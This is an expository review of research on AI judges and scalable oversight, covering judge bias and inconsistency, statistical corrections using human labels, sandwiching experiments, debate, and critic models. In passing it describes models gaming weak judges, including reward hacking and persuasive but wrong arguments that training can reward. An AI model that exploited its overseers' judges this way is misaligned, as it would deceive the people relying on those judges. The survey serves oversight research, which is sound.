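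Lowering the temperature stabilizes some judges more than others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), reducing it from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that the instability of two Qwen3 judges stayed about the same at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. The difficulty of the comparison mattered far more. The smaller judge's instability score was about 0.13 on an easy set of answer pairs and 0.38 on a hard one, where developers have more need of a good judge.

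These figures don't show that AI judges are more consistent than people, because Ayyagari reran only AI judges, while the usual human figures compare different people. Part of the disagreement between people is a real difference of opinion, which rerunning one model can't reveal. It is fairer to compare two different AI judges, and they disagree a good deal. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Sonnet judges ranked 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders, although the length limit that cut off some answers may have affected this.

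### Consistent mistakes

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of an AI judge repeating a mistake. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The judge missed this error in three separate runs when it saw only the reply, but caught it when it also saw the passages.

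A developer who checked this judge by rerunning it would have found it perfectly reliable. Paying for a better judge would not have helped much either. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, whose prices differed at least tenfold, on claims that people had checked against source texts. Each judge's score was the average of the share of bad claims it flagged and the share of good claims it left alone, so guessing would give 0.5. The best judge scored 0.587 without the sources, while the worst scored 0.775 with them.

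Acting on such a judge's feedback can make answers worse. In another experiment, a model revised its answers using comments from a judge that had not seen the instructions. The share of instructions the answers followed fell from 84% to 70%, whereas telling the model to revise without any comments raised it to 87%. The researchers work for a company, Hosho. This version of the test was stricter than most real uses, in which the judge at least sees the user's request.

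Other constant errors come from the judge itself. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in about 541,000 judgements. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for repeating their own verdicts. Yet when shown every pair in both orders, Qwen favoured one position 69% of the time and Gemini Flash 62.5%. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no such preference. Newer models were not always less biased. GPT-5.4, released in 2026, favoured one position 58% of the time.

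Averaging over both orders, as the Google team did, corrects for position bias but not for a bias towards some feature of the answer, such as its length. Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of length bias. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, in contrast to large effects reported in 2023. This is encouraging for AI feedback, but the result comes from one wording of the judge's instructions on one set of conversations. Reinforcement learning also optimises for whatever the reward favours, so a preference too weak to detect in a test may still affect the trained model.

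The same study shows that a judge's agreement with human preferences is a poor measure of how well it identifies correct answers. On MT-Bench, where experts chose between chatbot answers, all 21 judges matched the experts' choices 79% to 85% of the time, excluding ties. On JudgeBench, which labels answers by objective correctness on problems that include mathematics and coding, the judges' scores ranged from 64.5% to 96.4%.

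| Judge | Matched experts' preferences | Picked the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B have similar scores in the first column, but in the second, Llama's score is much closer to chance than to Claude's. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with human preferences could easily pick one that often rewards wrong answers. The top score is also evidence that a good AI judge can tell right from wrong on some difficult problems, though confirming this requires someone to have worked out the answers.

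Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 10%, but if they all fail on the same pairs, it is still wrong on 20%. Ayyagari's results suggest both independent and shared errors. He wrote down 15 pairs of models with an expected winner, for reasons such as one model being a newer version of the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed 12 of the expectations in every run, but only 8 were confirmed in every run by every judge. The other judges therefore exposed several doubtful verdicts that rerunning Gemini had not. On two of the 15 pairs, however, every judge contradicted the expectation. Answer length may explain one of these. The other could be a shared error or a wrong expectation, and adding more AI judges would not settle which.

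### Agreeing with experts more than experts agree

The most demanding comparison with people is *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the company Sovrano AI. They had 47 finance, marketing, business and product specialists write 413 questions based on cases from their own careers, and six leading models answered each question. Two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it, which took over 4,000 hours in total. The researchers then had an AI judge, DeepSeek V4-Pro, grade the same answers. They chose a judge from outside the six because Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had found that language models favour their own writing.

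The AI judge agreed with the experts more than they agreed with each other. When two experts ranked the answers to the same question, they put a given pair in the same order about 67% of the time, compared with about 74% for the AI judge and an expert. (These percentages are converted from the paper's rank correlations, 0.34 and 0.47.) The AI judge also put the six models in the same overall order as the experts did.

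Arnal and colleagues nevertheless consider the result misleading, because the judge exaggerated the differences between models. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts gave the best model 4.14 on average and the worst 3.04, a gap of 1.10 points. The AI judge gave them 4.54 and 2.72, a gap of 1.82. The researchers think this exaggeration produced the higher agreement, but it can't be the whole explanation, since stretching every score away from the middle doesn't change the order of the answers.

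Random error offers a better explanation of how an AI judge can agree with an expert more than a second expert does. Two experts' scores for the same answers had a correlation of only 0.29. Suppose each expert's score is the answer's real quality plus an independent random error. A judge that measured quality perfectly would then have a correlation of √0.29, or about 0.54, with each expert. An AI judge with consistent biases would also exceed 0.29, as long as its biases vary less from answer to answer than the experts' random errors do.

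High agreement of this kind is evidence that the judge is more consistent than a single expert, but much weaker evidence that it is right. Averaging the ratings of ten experts removes most of their random error, whereas one AI judge's biases remain even after averaging ten runs. The AI judge may still be the better choice for a developer who can afford only one expert per answer. Arnal and colleagues tested only one judge, and their questions have no objectively right answers to check its judgments against.

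### Why more AI labels stop helping

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, work out what a constant error costs in training. A model learns by following a gradient, the adjustment to its parameters that a batch of labels calls for. If all the labels come from an AI judge, the expected squared error of that gradient is

$$B^2 + \frac{s^2}{N}$$

B is the bias, or how far the AI labels pull the average adjustment away from the right one. N is the number of labels, and s² is the variance of the adjustment across labels. Only the second term shrinks as N grows. The table compares the AI labels with unbiased labels that vary equally, using B = 0.1 for the AI labels and s = 1 for both.

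| Labels | Error with AI labels | Error with unbiased labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 |
| 1,000 | 0.0110 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0001 |
| No limit | 0.0100 | 0 |

In this example, 100 unbiased labels are as good as an unlimited supply of AI labels. In general, no number of AI labels is worth more than s²/B² unbiased ones.

In the formula, a more consistent judge has a smaller s², which matters less as the number of labels grows. If a developer with 10,000 labels switched to a judge with half the variance, the error would fall from 0.0101 to 0.01005. With only ten labels, the same change would nearly halve the error, from 0.11 to 0.06. The main attraction of AI labels is that a developer can collect a great many of them, and with that many, greater consistency barely reduces the error.

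Whether AI labels save money therefore depends on the size of the bias. At the 2023 prices in Google's estimate, 10,000 labels from GPT-4 would cost about $570. With a bias of 0.1, they are as accurate as slightly fewer than 100 unbiased human labels, which would cost $67. With a bias of 0.01, the error falls to 0.0002, and matching it would take 5,000 unbiased human labels, which would cost $3,350. Nobody knows a real judge's bias in advance, and it changes with the task.

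Human labels have biases too, as Wen and colleagues' hurried readers showed, so the table's right-hand column does not describe real people. If human labels also had a bias of 0.1, 100 of them would leave an error of 0.02, and adding more could never bring it below 0.01. On tasks that people judge badly, an AI judge might well be less biased than they are.

Frankel and colleagues' analysis can't detect a bias that people and the AI judge share, because it treats the human labels as correct and measures B as the distance from them. If both prefer confident answers, for example, that preference adds nothing to B.

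### How far correct labels stretch

Developers can combine the two kinds of label by collecting a few correct ones and using them to measure the AI judge's error. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much this can save when the goal is to estimate a model's score, such as the share of questions it answers correctly.

Without such a correction, even an accurate judge can rank models wrongly. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 10 more, and Model B gets all 100 right. If the judge marks their answers against its own, it gives A 90, because it agrees with A on those 80 and on the 10 that both get wrong, but it gives B only 80. Dorner and colleagues found a similar problem with real models. They used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which were right 79% of the time, as the answer key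 for ten leading models on a knowledge test called MMLU, and the resulting ranking was badly out of order.

A judge can agree with the truth most of the time and still rank models wrongly. A judge that agrees with it 85% of the time could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Its ranking is therefore certain to be right only when the models' true scores differ by more than 30 points, and leading models often differ by two or three.

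The standard correction starts with n answers that have both a true score and a judge's score (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and a much larger number N with only a judge's score. The estimate of the model's true score is

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{s}_n - \lambda \left( \bar{j}_n - \bar{j}_N \right)$$

The first term is the average true score in the checked sample. The bracket compares the judge's average score in that sample with its average score in the large sample. If the judge passed unusually many of the checked answers, the checked sample was probably easy, so the formula lowers the estimate. The number λ sets the size of this adjustment. The judge's bias affects both of its averages equally, so it cancels out.

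When N is very large, the judge's overall average is known almost exactly, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left( \sigma_s^2 - 2\lambda \rho \, \sigma_s \sigma_j + \lambda^2 \sigma_j^2 \right)$$

Here σ_s and σ_j are the standard deviations of the true scores and the judge's scores, and ρ is the correlation between the two. The best choice is λ = ρσ_s/σ_j, which gives

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\right)$$

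With the n true scores alone, the variance would be σ_s²/n. The judge therefore makes each true score worth 1/(1 − ρ²) true scores used alone, however many answers the judge scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better with the same data.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge passes 85% of its right answers and rejects 60% of its wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers:

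| | Judge passes | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76.5 | 13.5 |
| Wrong answers | 4 | 6 |

Although the judge agrees with the truth 82.5% of the time, the correlation ρ is only 0.34, so ρ² is 0.116 and the factor is about 1.13. With unlimited AI labels, 100 correct labels are as useful as about 113 would be without them.

The judge helps so little because most of the answers it rejects are right. Dorner and colleagues' main theorem shows that this problem is general. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right, then ρ² is at most one half and the factor is at most two.

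Counting mistakes helps explain the limit. The judge's mistakes are the right answers it rejects plus the wrong answers it passes. The model's mistakes are all the wrong answers, whether the judge rejects or passes them. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, it must reject at least as many right answers as wrong ones, so a rejected answer is at most 50% likely to be wrong. If the model gets ten of every 100 answers wrong, even a judge that rejects all ten, but also rejects ten right answers, has a factor of only 1.8.

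In Dorner and colleagues' tests, the factor stayed below two in almost every case, and on MMLU it was often much lower. The exception was when the best models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the model it was evaluating.

The theorem covers unbiased estimates of a model's score from randomly chosen questions. It does not limit what a model can learn from AI labels in training, where the aim is to improve the answers rather than to measure them. The limit can also be higher when the judge finds checking easier than the model finds answering. It rises to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, and to 20 if it makes a tenth as many. People who expect AI feedback to improve oversight hope for judges like these. The theorem applies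 to human judges too, so a crowdworker who is right less often than the model adds just as little as an AI judge would.

When developers test a new leading model, the available judges are usually older or weaker models. With these judges, developers still need at least half as many correct labels as they would without them.

### Correcting AI labels

Frankel and colleagues found that the same obstacle reappears in training. Unbiased methods use the human labels to remove the AI judge's error from the gradient, which leaves a squared error of at least s²(1 − ρ²)/n, where n is the number of human labels and ρ is now the correlation between the adjustments that the two kinds of label call for. More AI labels can't lower it. Their own method, ABC-Align, deliberately leaves in some of the bias. With unlimited AI labels and the best possible mixture, the error V satisfies

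$$\frac{1}{V} = \frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{n}{s^2(1 - \rho^2)}$$

In the earlier example, with B = 0.1, s = 1 and 100 human labels, either kind of label alone gives an error of 0.01. If ρ is 0.7, the best unbiased correction gives an error of 0.0051, equivalent to having 196 human labels, and the best mixture gives 0.0034, equivalent to having 296. In practice, the method has to estimate the bias during training, so it will do worse than this.

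Frankel and colleagues tried it on reward models with about 80,000 preference pairs. They kept the human labels for 5% of the pairs and had small reward models label the rest. The table gives the share of held-out pairs on which the trained reward model scored the right answer higher.

| AI judge's agreement with human labels | Human labels only | Both, uncorrected | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
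|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Adding labels from a good judge helped even without correction, but adding labels from a poor one hurt. ABC-Align did best in every row. In the last row, the judge was an untrained scoring layer that agreed with people half the time, no better than chance, so its labels should not have helped. Yet ABC-Align still raised accuracy from 66% to 71%. Some of its advantage may therefore come from something other than the information in the AI labels.

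In most of their other tests, Frankel and colleagues made the AI labels by randomly flipping correct ones, which produces noise instead of bias. One of these tests used UltraFeedback, with GPT-4's ratings standing in for human labels. ABC-Align reached 72% accuracy with 5% of those labels, while training on trusted labels alone reached only 68% with 30% of them. ABC-Align therefore needed far fewer trusted labels, but on a fairly easy version of the problem.

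Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, tested a correction on AI judges with a built-in bias. Their method adapts DPO, the training method used for Zephyr. On the pairs with trusted labels, it calculates the training loss once with those labels and once with the AI judge's. The difference estimates how much the judge's errors distort the loss, and the method subtracts this estimate from the loss on all the AI-labelled pairs.

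The summary test used a small Qwen3 judge adjusted to favour longer summaries, so it agreed with the trusted labels only 63% of the time. A model trained on trusted labels for 20% of the pairs and the judge's uncorrected labels for the rest beat the reference summaries 71.8% of the time. Correcting for the bias raised this to 74.6%, while training on trusted labels throughout gave 81.6%. Correction therefore closed a little over a quarter of the gap between the uncorrected mixture and fully trusted labels. With 10% trusted labels, it did about as well as the uncorrected mixture did with 30%. In the dialogue test, where the judge was adjusted to favour text resembling its own, correction raised the result from 57.0% to 59.7%, which is within the margin of error.

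In the summary and dialogue tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the trusted labels and also judged the results, and no people took part. Correction therefore brought the trained models closer to another AI's preferences. A second evaluator, GPT-6 Luna, also preferred the corrected models, but by a slightly smaller margin.

Correction can save labels in evaluation as well. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate how often a model fails from two properties of the judge: how often it rejects bad answers and how often it rejects good ones. The judge in the worked example rejects 60% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, or 19.5% of all answers. Working backwards gives the true failure rate:

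$$\frac{0.195 - 0.15}{0.60 - 0.15} = 0.10$$

If we wrongly estimated from a small sample of human labels that the judge rejects 17% of right answers, the same calculation would give a failure rate of about 6%. Shen and colleagues limit such errors by keeping both properties within the range that is plausible given the human labels. This adds a little bias but makes the estimate steadier, and it reduced the squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. Treating cases separately by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when human labels were scarcest. If the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more labels.

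A correction for a judge's bias also goes out of date. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges trained to pick the correct one of two answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. Judges trained on answers from older, weaker models were 1 to 6 percentage points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger ones. Training them on the stronger models' answers instead usually recovered several points. Reinforcement learning changes the model in a similar way, so a developer who measures a judge's bias at the start of training may be correcting for the wrong bias by the end. The developer can collect more trusted labels as the model changes, but this uses up part of the saving.

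In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) consider how to divide a fixed budget between correct labels and cheaper human help. For example, two AI models might each assess how risky a social media post is. A moderator can quickly say which assessment seems closer to the truth, or investigate the post and establish the truth at greater cost. The comparisons are worth buying when they provide enough information for their price. But with no correct labels, or a negligible share of them, the estimate may not approach the true value however much other data the developer collects. Developers can buy the labels needed for correction when people can judge the task, but need another source for them when people cannot.

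## Judges who know less than the model they judge

The oversight claim concerns tasks for which nobody can supply trusted labels, so researchers have to simulate that situation to test it. They give a judge questions that it cannot answer reliably but somebody else can. A more capable AI model helps the judge, and the researchers compare the judge's verdicts with the reference answers.

### Sandwiching

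Ajeya Cotra proposed the standard design, called sandwiching, in 2021. The model is sandwiched between non-experts, who know less than it does about the task, and experts, who know more. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting the experts or anything the experts have written. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts mark the result.

Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has been trained on far more medical research than any doctor has read, along with a lot of outdated research and bad advice from social media. People with no medical training would try to make it give only sound advice, without consulting doctors or textbooks. They would have to decide for themselves when to believe it, as everyone would with a model that outperformed all the experts. But here doctors could check afterwards how often the untrained people had been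 wrong.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. People could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Five people answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which draws on school, university and professional exams. Five others answered 100 questions about short stories that they had too little time to read. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained by RLHF to be helpful.

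| Share of answers that were right | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about ten percentage points higher than the model's best score alone on both tasks. They developed their own ways of checking its answers. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time so that the model could not stay consistent with its last answer. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

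Participants saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which of their methods worked. Nobody could get that feedback on a task too hard for experts, but it seems to have made little difference here, since accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves. Bowman and colleagues also dropped one person from each group for doing too well alone (84% and 89%). This kept the participants below the model's level, as the design requires, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

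The model also made people too confident, which is a more serious problem for oversight. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy. Answers with 99% confidence in the combined vote were right only 81% of the time.

### Confirmation bias in assisted judging

A person can score well with a model's help without judging anything the model writes. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of about 48. The model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person answers the 30 familiar questions and copies the model on the other 70, the score is 30 + 42 = 72. The 12-point gain over the model comes entirely from questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the gain would shrink to one or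 two points.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data in *Confirmation bias* and found signs of this strategy. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to answer correctly when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. This may be because they talked longer about harder questions, but the pattern doesn't support the idea that cross-examining the model produced the gains.

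Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects that few participants knew: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants were told that the model was right most of the time but not always. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right exactly 75% of the time, which meant that anyone who always accepted it would score 75%.

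In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still significantly below what they would have achieved by always agreeing with the model. The typical participant moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less far than when it was right. Someone who began at 50% confidence in the model's answer would on average have moved to 82% when it was right and 69% when it was wrong.

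The second experiment gave people much better conditions. The team paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning first. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4 to help them test its answer. Those with the list got 73% right, compared with 74% for the others. After doing their research, both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The list should have counteracted it, and experts thought at least one check for each of GPT-4's wrong answers was likely to point towards the truth.

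In the first experiment, half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. This result is more encouraging, because a supervisor matters most in these cases and debate is based on presenting both sides.

### Debate over a hidden text

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate. Two equally capable AI models argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors. The method relies on a false answer being harder to defend than a true one when a capable opponent is looking for flaws. If that holds, telling the truth is the best way to win, and the judge only has to follow the argument rather than work out the answer.

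*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The judge could not read the story, but the debaters could quote from it over three rounds, and a program marked each quotation as genuine or not. The comparison was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model that has to argue for an assigned answer. That answer is wrong half the time.

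| What the judge had | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered more than half of the accuracy lost by hiding the text. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model without access to the story found most convincing. This made the judge more accurate, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more, but more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. The difference matters for AI feedback because training rewards whatever persuades the judge.

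The judges in the debate experiment lacked only the story, and verified quotations gave them parts of it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. A developer supervising a more capable model often faces a different problem, because the judge can see the whole answer but can't follow it.

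### Debate when nothing is hidden

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind examined whether weaker models can judge stronger ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of varying ability judged. In three of the nine tasks, the debaters could read an article that was hidden from the judge. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

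When the article was hidden from the judges, debate helped all but the weakest of them, although showing them the article worked better. When nothing was hidden, the benefit was small or absent. On the text-only tasks, GPT-3.5 judged slightly better after a debate than alone, while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change. The weakest judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, both did worse with a debate. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time.

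Kenton and colleagues also tested a model arguing for the answer it had selected, as it would in training. When the model argued alone, it convinced the judge about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

Overall accuracy can hide the importance of this change. Suppose a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. A judge who approves every answer is right 84% of the time. A second judge, after a debate, approves 90% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so it is right 83.6% of the time. The judges are almost equally accurate, but only the second rewards right answers more often than wrong ones. The first rewards both equally, so training on its verdicts cannot favour right answers.

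Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, therefore argue that accuracy is the wrong measure. They note that trusting today's mostly truthful models would beat any form of oversight that uses a weak judge, although it involves no oversight at all. They propose measuring how much more an AI earns by arguing for the truth:

$$\text{score difference} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

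The probability p_true is what the judge assigns to the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p_false is what the judge assigns to the false answer after an AI has argued for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. A judge who believes every argument assigns 1 in both cases, so the difference is zero.

In a small test with 100 school maths problems, debate did best on this measure. A simplified version of RLHF, in which the judge reads one argument for one answer and says how likely that answer is to be right, did no better than using the judge's own opinion.

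### A critic for a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers the most direct comparison with AI feedback. It tests whether a weak AI judge can tell which of a stronger model's answers deserve a reward. The stronger model writes an answer and defends it. A second copy of that model acts as critic and says whether it agrees and why. Neither has to argue for something it considers false. The judge, which sees the problem and the answer throughout, then marks the answer right or wrong.

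Elasky and colleagues compared four versions:

- The judge sees only the problem and the answer. This is the closest match to plain AI feedback.
- The judge also reads the model's defence of its answer.
- The judge sees the answer and the critic's opening statement.
- The judge reads a full debate between the model and the critic.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out the rule behind some coloured grids and applies it to a new one. To count as correct, a program had to pass hidden tests and a puzzle answer had to match the solution exactly.

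The measure was macro-F1, which stops a judge from scoring well by approving everything. For the wrong answers, precision is the share of those the judge marked wrong that really were wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong answers that it caught. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's F1 scores for wrong and right answers. If 74 of 100 answers are right, a judge who approves them all has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of 0.43.

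The table gives gains in hundredths of a point of macro-F1. The percentages are the share of problems each model solves by itself.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Critic's opening against answer only | Full debate against one-sided defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +18.5 | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +17.7 | +14.0 |
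| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +14.0 | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | −1.6 | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | +2.3 | −0.2 |

The gains are large for three pairs of models, but the other two pairs show no statistically significant differences. Unlike Khan and colleagues' judges, these judges could see the whole problem, so the critic helped them assess the answer rather than passing on hidden facts. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three pairs with large gains, adding the later speeches left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged, so a developer could save money by skipping them.

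Code appears among both the successes and the failures, so the task alone does not explain the pattern. Elasky and colleagues attribute it to whether the critic spots wrong answers better than the judge does alone, and whether the judge checks what the critic writes. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also did less checking of their own when a critic was present. gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With only five pairs, this explanation is plausible but not established.

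For training, it matters which errors the critic removes, and these differed between the two judges. After reading the critic's opening, the Qwen3.5-35B judge approved 35 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and slightly more of the right ones. Claude Opus 4.5, judging alone, rejected many right answers to puzzles it could not solve. With the critic, it approved 33 points more of the right answers, but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones.

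### Using the critic as the judge

A developer who has a strong critic could also use it as the judge. Elasky and colleagues tried this with the first pair in the table. They also tried shorter instructions that no longer told the judge to distrust the model's defence. The scores are macro-F1.

| Judge and instructions | Answer only | Answer and critic's opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.661 | 0.846 |
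| Qwen3.5-35B, shorter | 0.746 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.801 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, shorter | 0.788 | 0.846 |

The critic adds 18.5 points over the small judge with its original instructions. Rewording those instructions gave nearly half of that gain. Replacing the small judge with the critic's own model gave about three-quarters, so the critic adds about five points over that model working as the judge. The critic's advantage over plain AI feedback therefore depends on which judge the developer would otherwise have used.

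The case for keeping the weak judge is that the developer may have reason to trust it after thorough testing or long use, while the stronger model is under suspicion. But the right-hand column casts doubt on how much supervision that judge provides. The score is almost identical whichever judge reads the critic's statement, and in all three successful pairs the judge's score came within three points of the critic's own. The judges did write out checks, but their results are what one would expect if they mostly adopted the critic's view.

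That worked well because the critics were good and were not rewarded for misleading anyone. A model in training might learn to write criticism that wins rewards instead of criticism that is true. Elasky and colleagues measured only the quality of the labels and did not train a model on them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains a stronger model on rewards from a weaker AI judge that stays fixed throughout. It reports less reward hacking, meaning that the model gained less by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

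### Wider gaps and other judges

Debate becomes less useful if the judge falls too far behind. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models of different abilities debate and judge questions about common misconceptions. They measured general ability by Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between models' answers. Under the Elo formula, a model that is g points weaker wins with probability

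$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{g/400}}$$

so with a gap of 400 points, people prefer the weaker model's answer only one time in eleven.

In single debates, stronger judges were more accurate, while the debaters' strength made little difference. Engels and colleagues used this trend to estimate how well supervision would work in a chain, with a trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one, which then supervises another. They put the chance of success at 51.7% across a 400-point gap, and lower across wider gaps. A judge who picks a side at random in a debate is right half the time, so a supervisor with a 51.7% success rate adds almost nothing. Success was only 9–14% in three other oversight games, but random play almost never wins those.

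Recent results on AI judges are also mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. If debate helps people but not weaker models, as the title says, a method that works with human judges may fail when a developer replaces them with AI.

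Weak judges may do better when the two models cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse, perhaps because they could learn more from the conflict. But if the two models share a mistake, they have no disagreement to resolve, so cooperation removes some of the protection an opponent is meant to provide.

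### Does trusting the helper assume the answer?

All these methods use one AI to help supervise another, so they can be criticised as circular. The forum post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* compares the reasoning to a proof by induction with no base case, because nobody has yet shown how to build the first safe assistant. Its author would prefer developers to train AI only for tasks that people feel they can competently judge. AI-assisted judgement could then be an extra check, and developers would release a system only if people approved of it both with and without AI help.

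Recchia and colleagues found this problem in practice. Half of their freelancers had a list of checks that GPT-4 had written for its own answers, yet they too became more confident in its mistakes. The problem also applies to plain AI feedback, where the developer trusts the judge without even seeing an opposing argument.

The usual reply is that the helper doesn't have to be trustworthy if checking an argument is easier than producing one. For example, anyone can check a stranger's sudoku solution by looking at the rows, columns and boxes. In debate, neither side has to be honest, as long as one debater can find the flaw in the other's case and point to it in a way the judge can verify.

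Elasky and colleagues found some support for the first half of this. The stronger models solved 60–74% of the problems but judged 76–91% of answers correctly, so checking was easier for them than solving. But this was also true in the two pairs where the critic didn't help. The reply to the circularity objection requires a weaker judge to be able to check a strong model's criticism, and the strong model's ability to check answers doesn't guarantee that.

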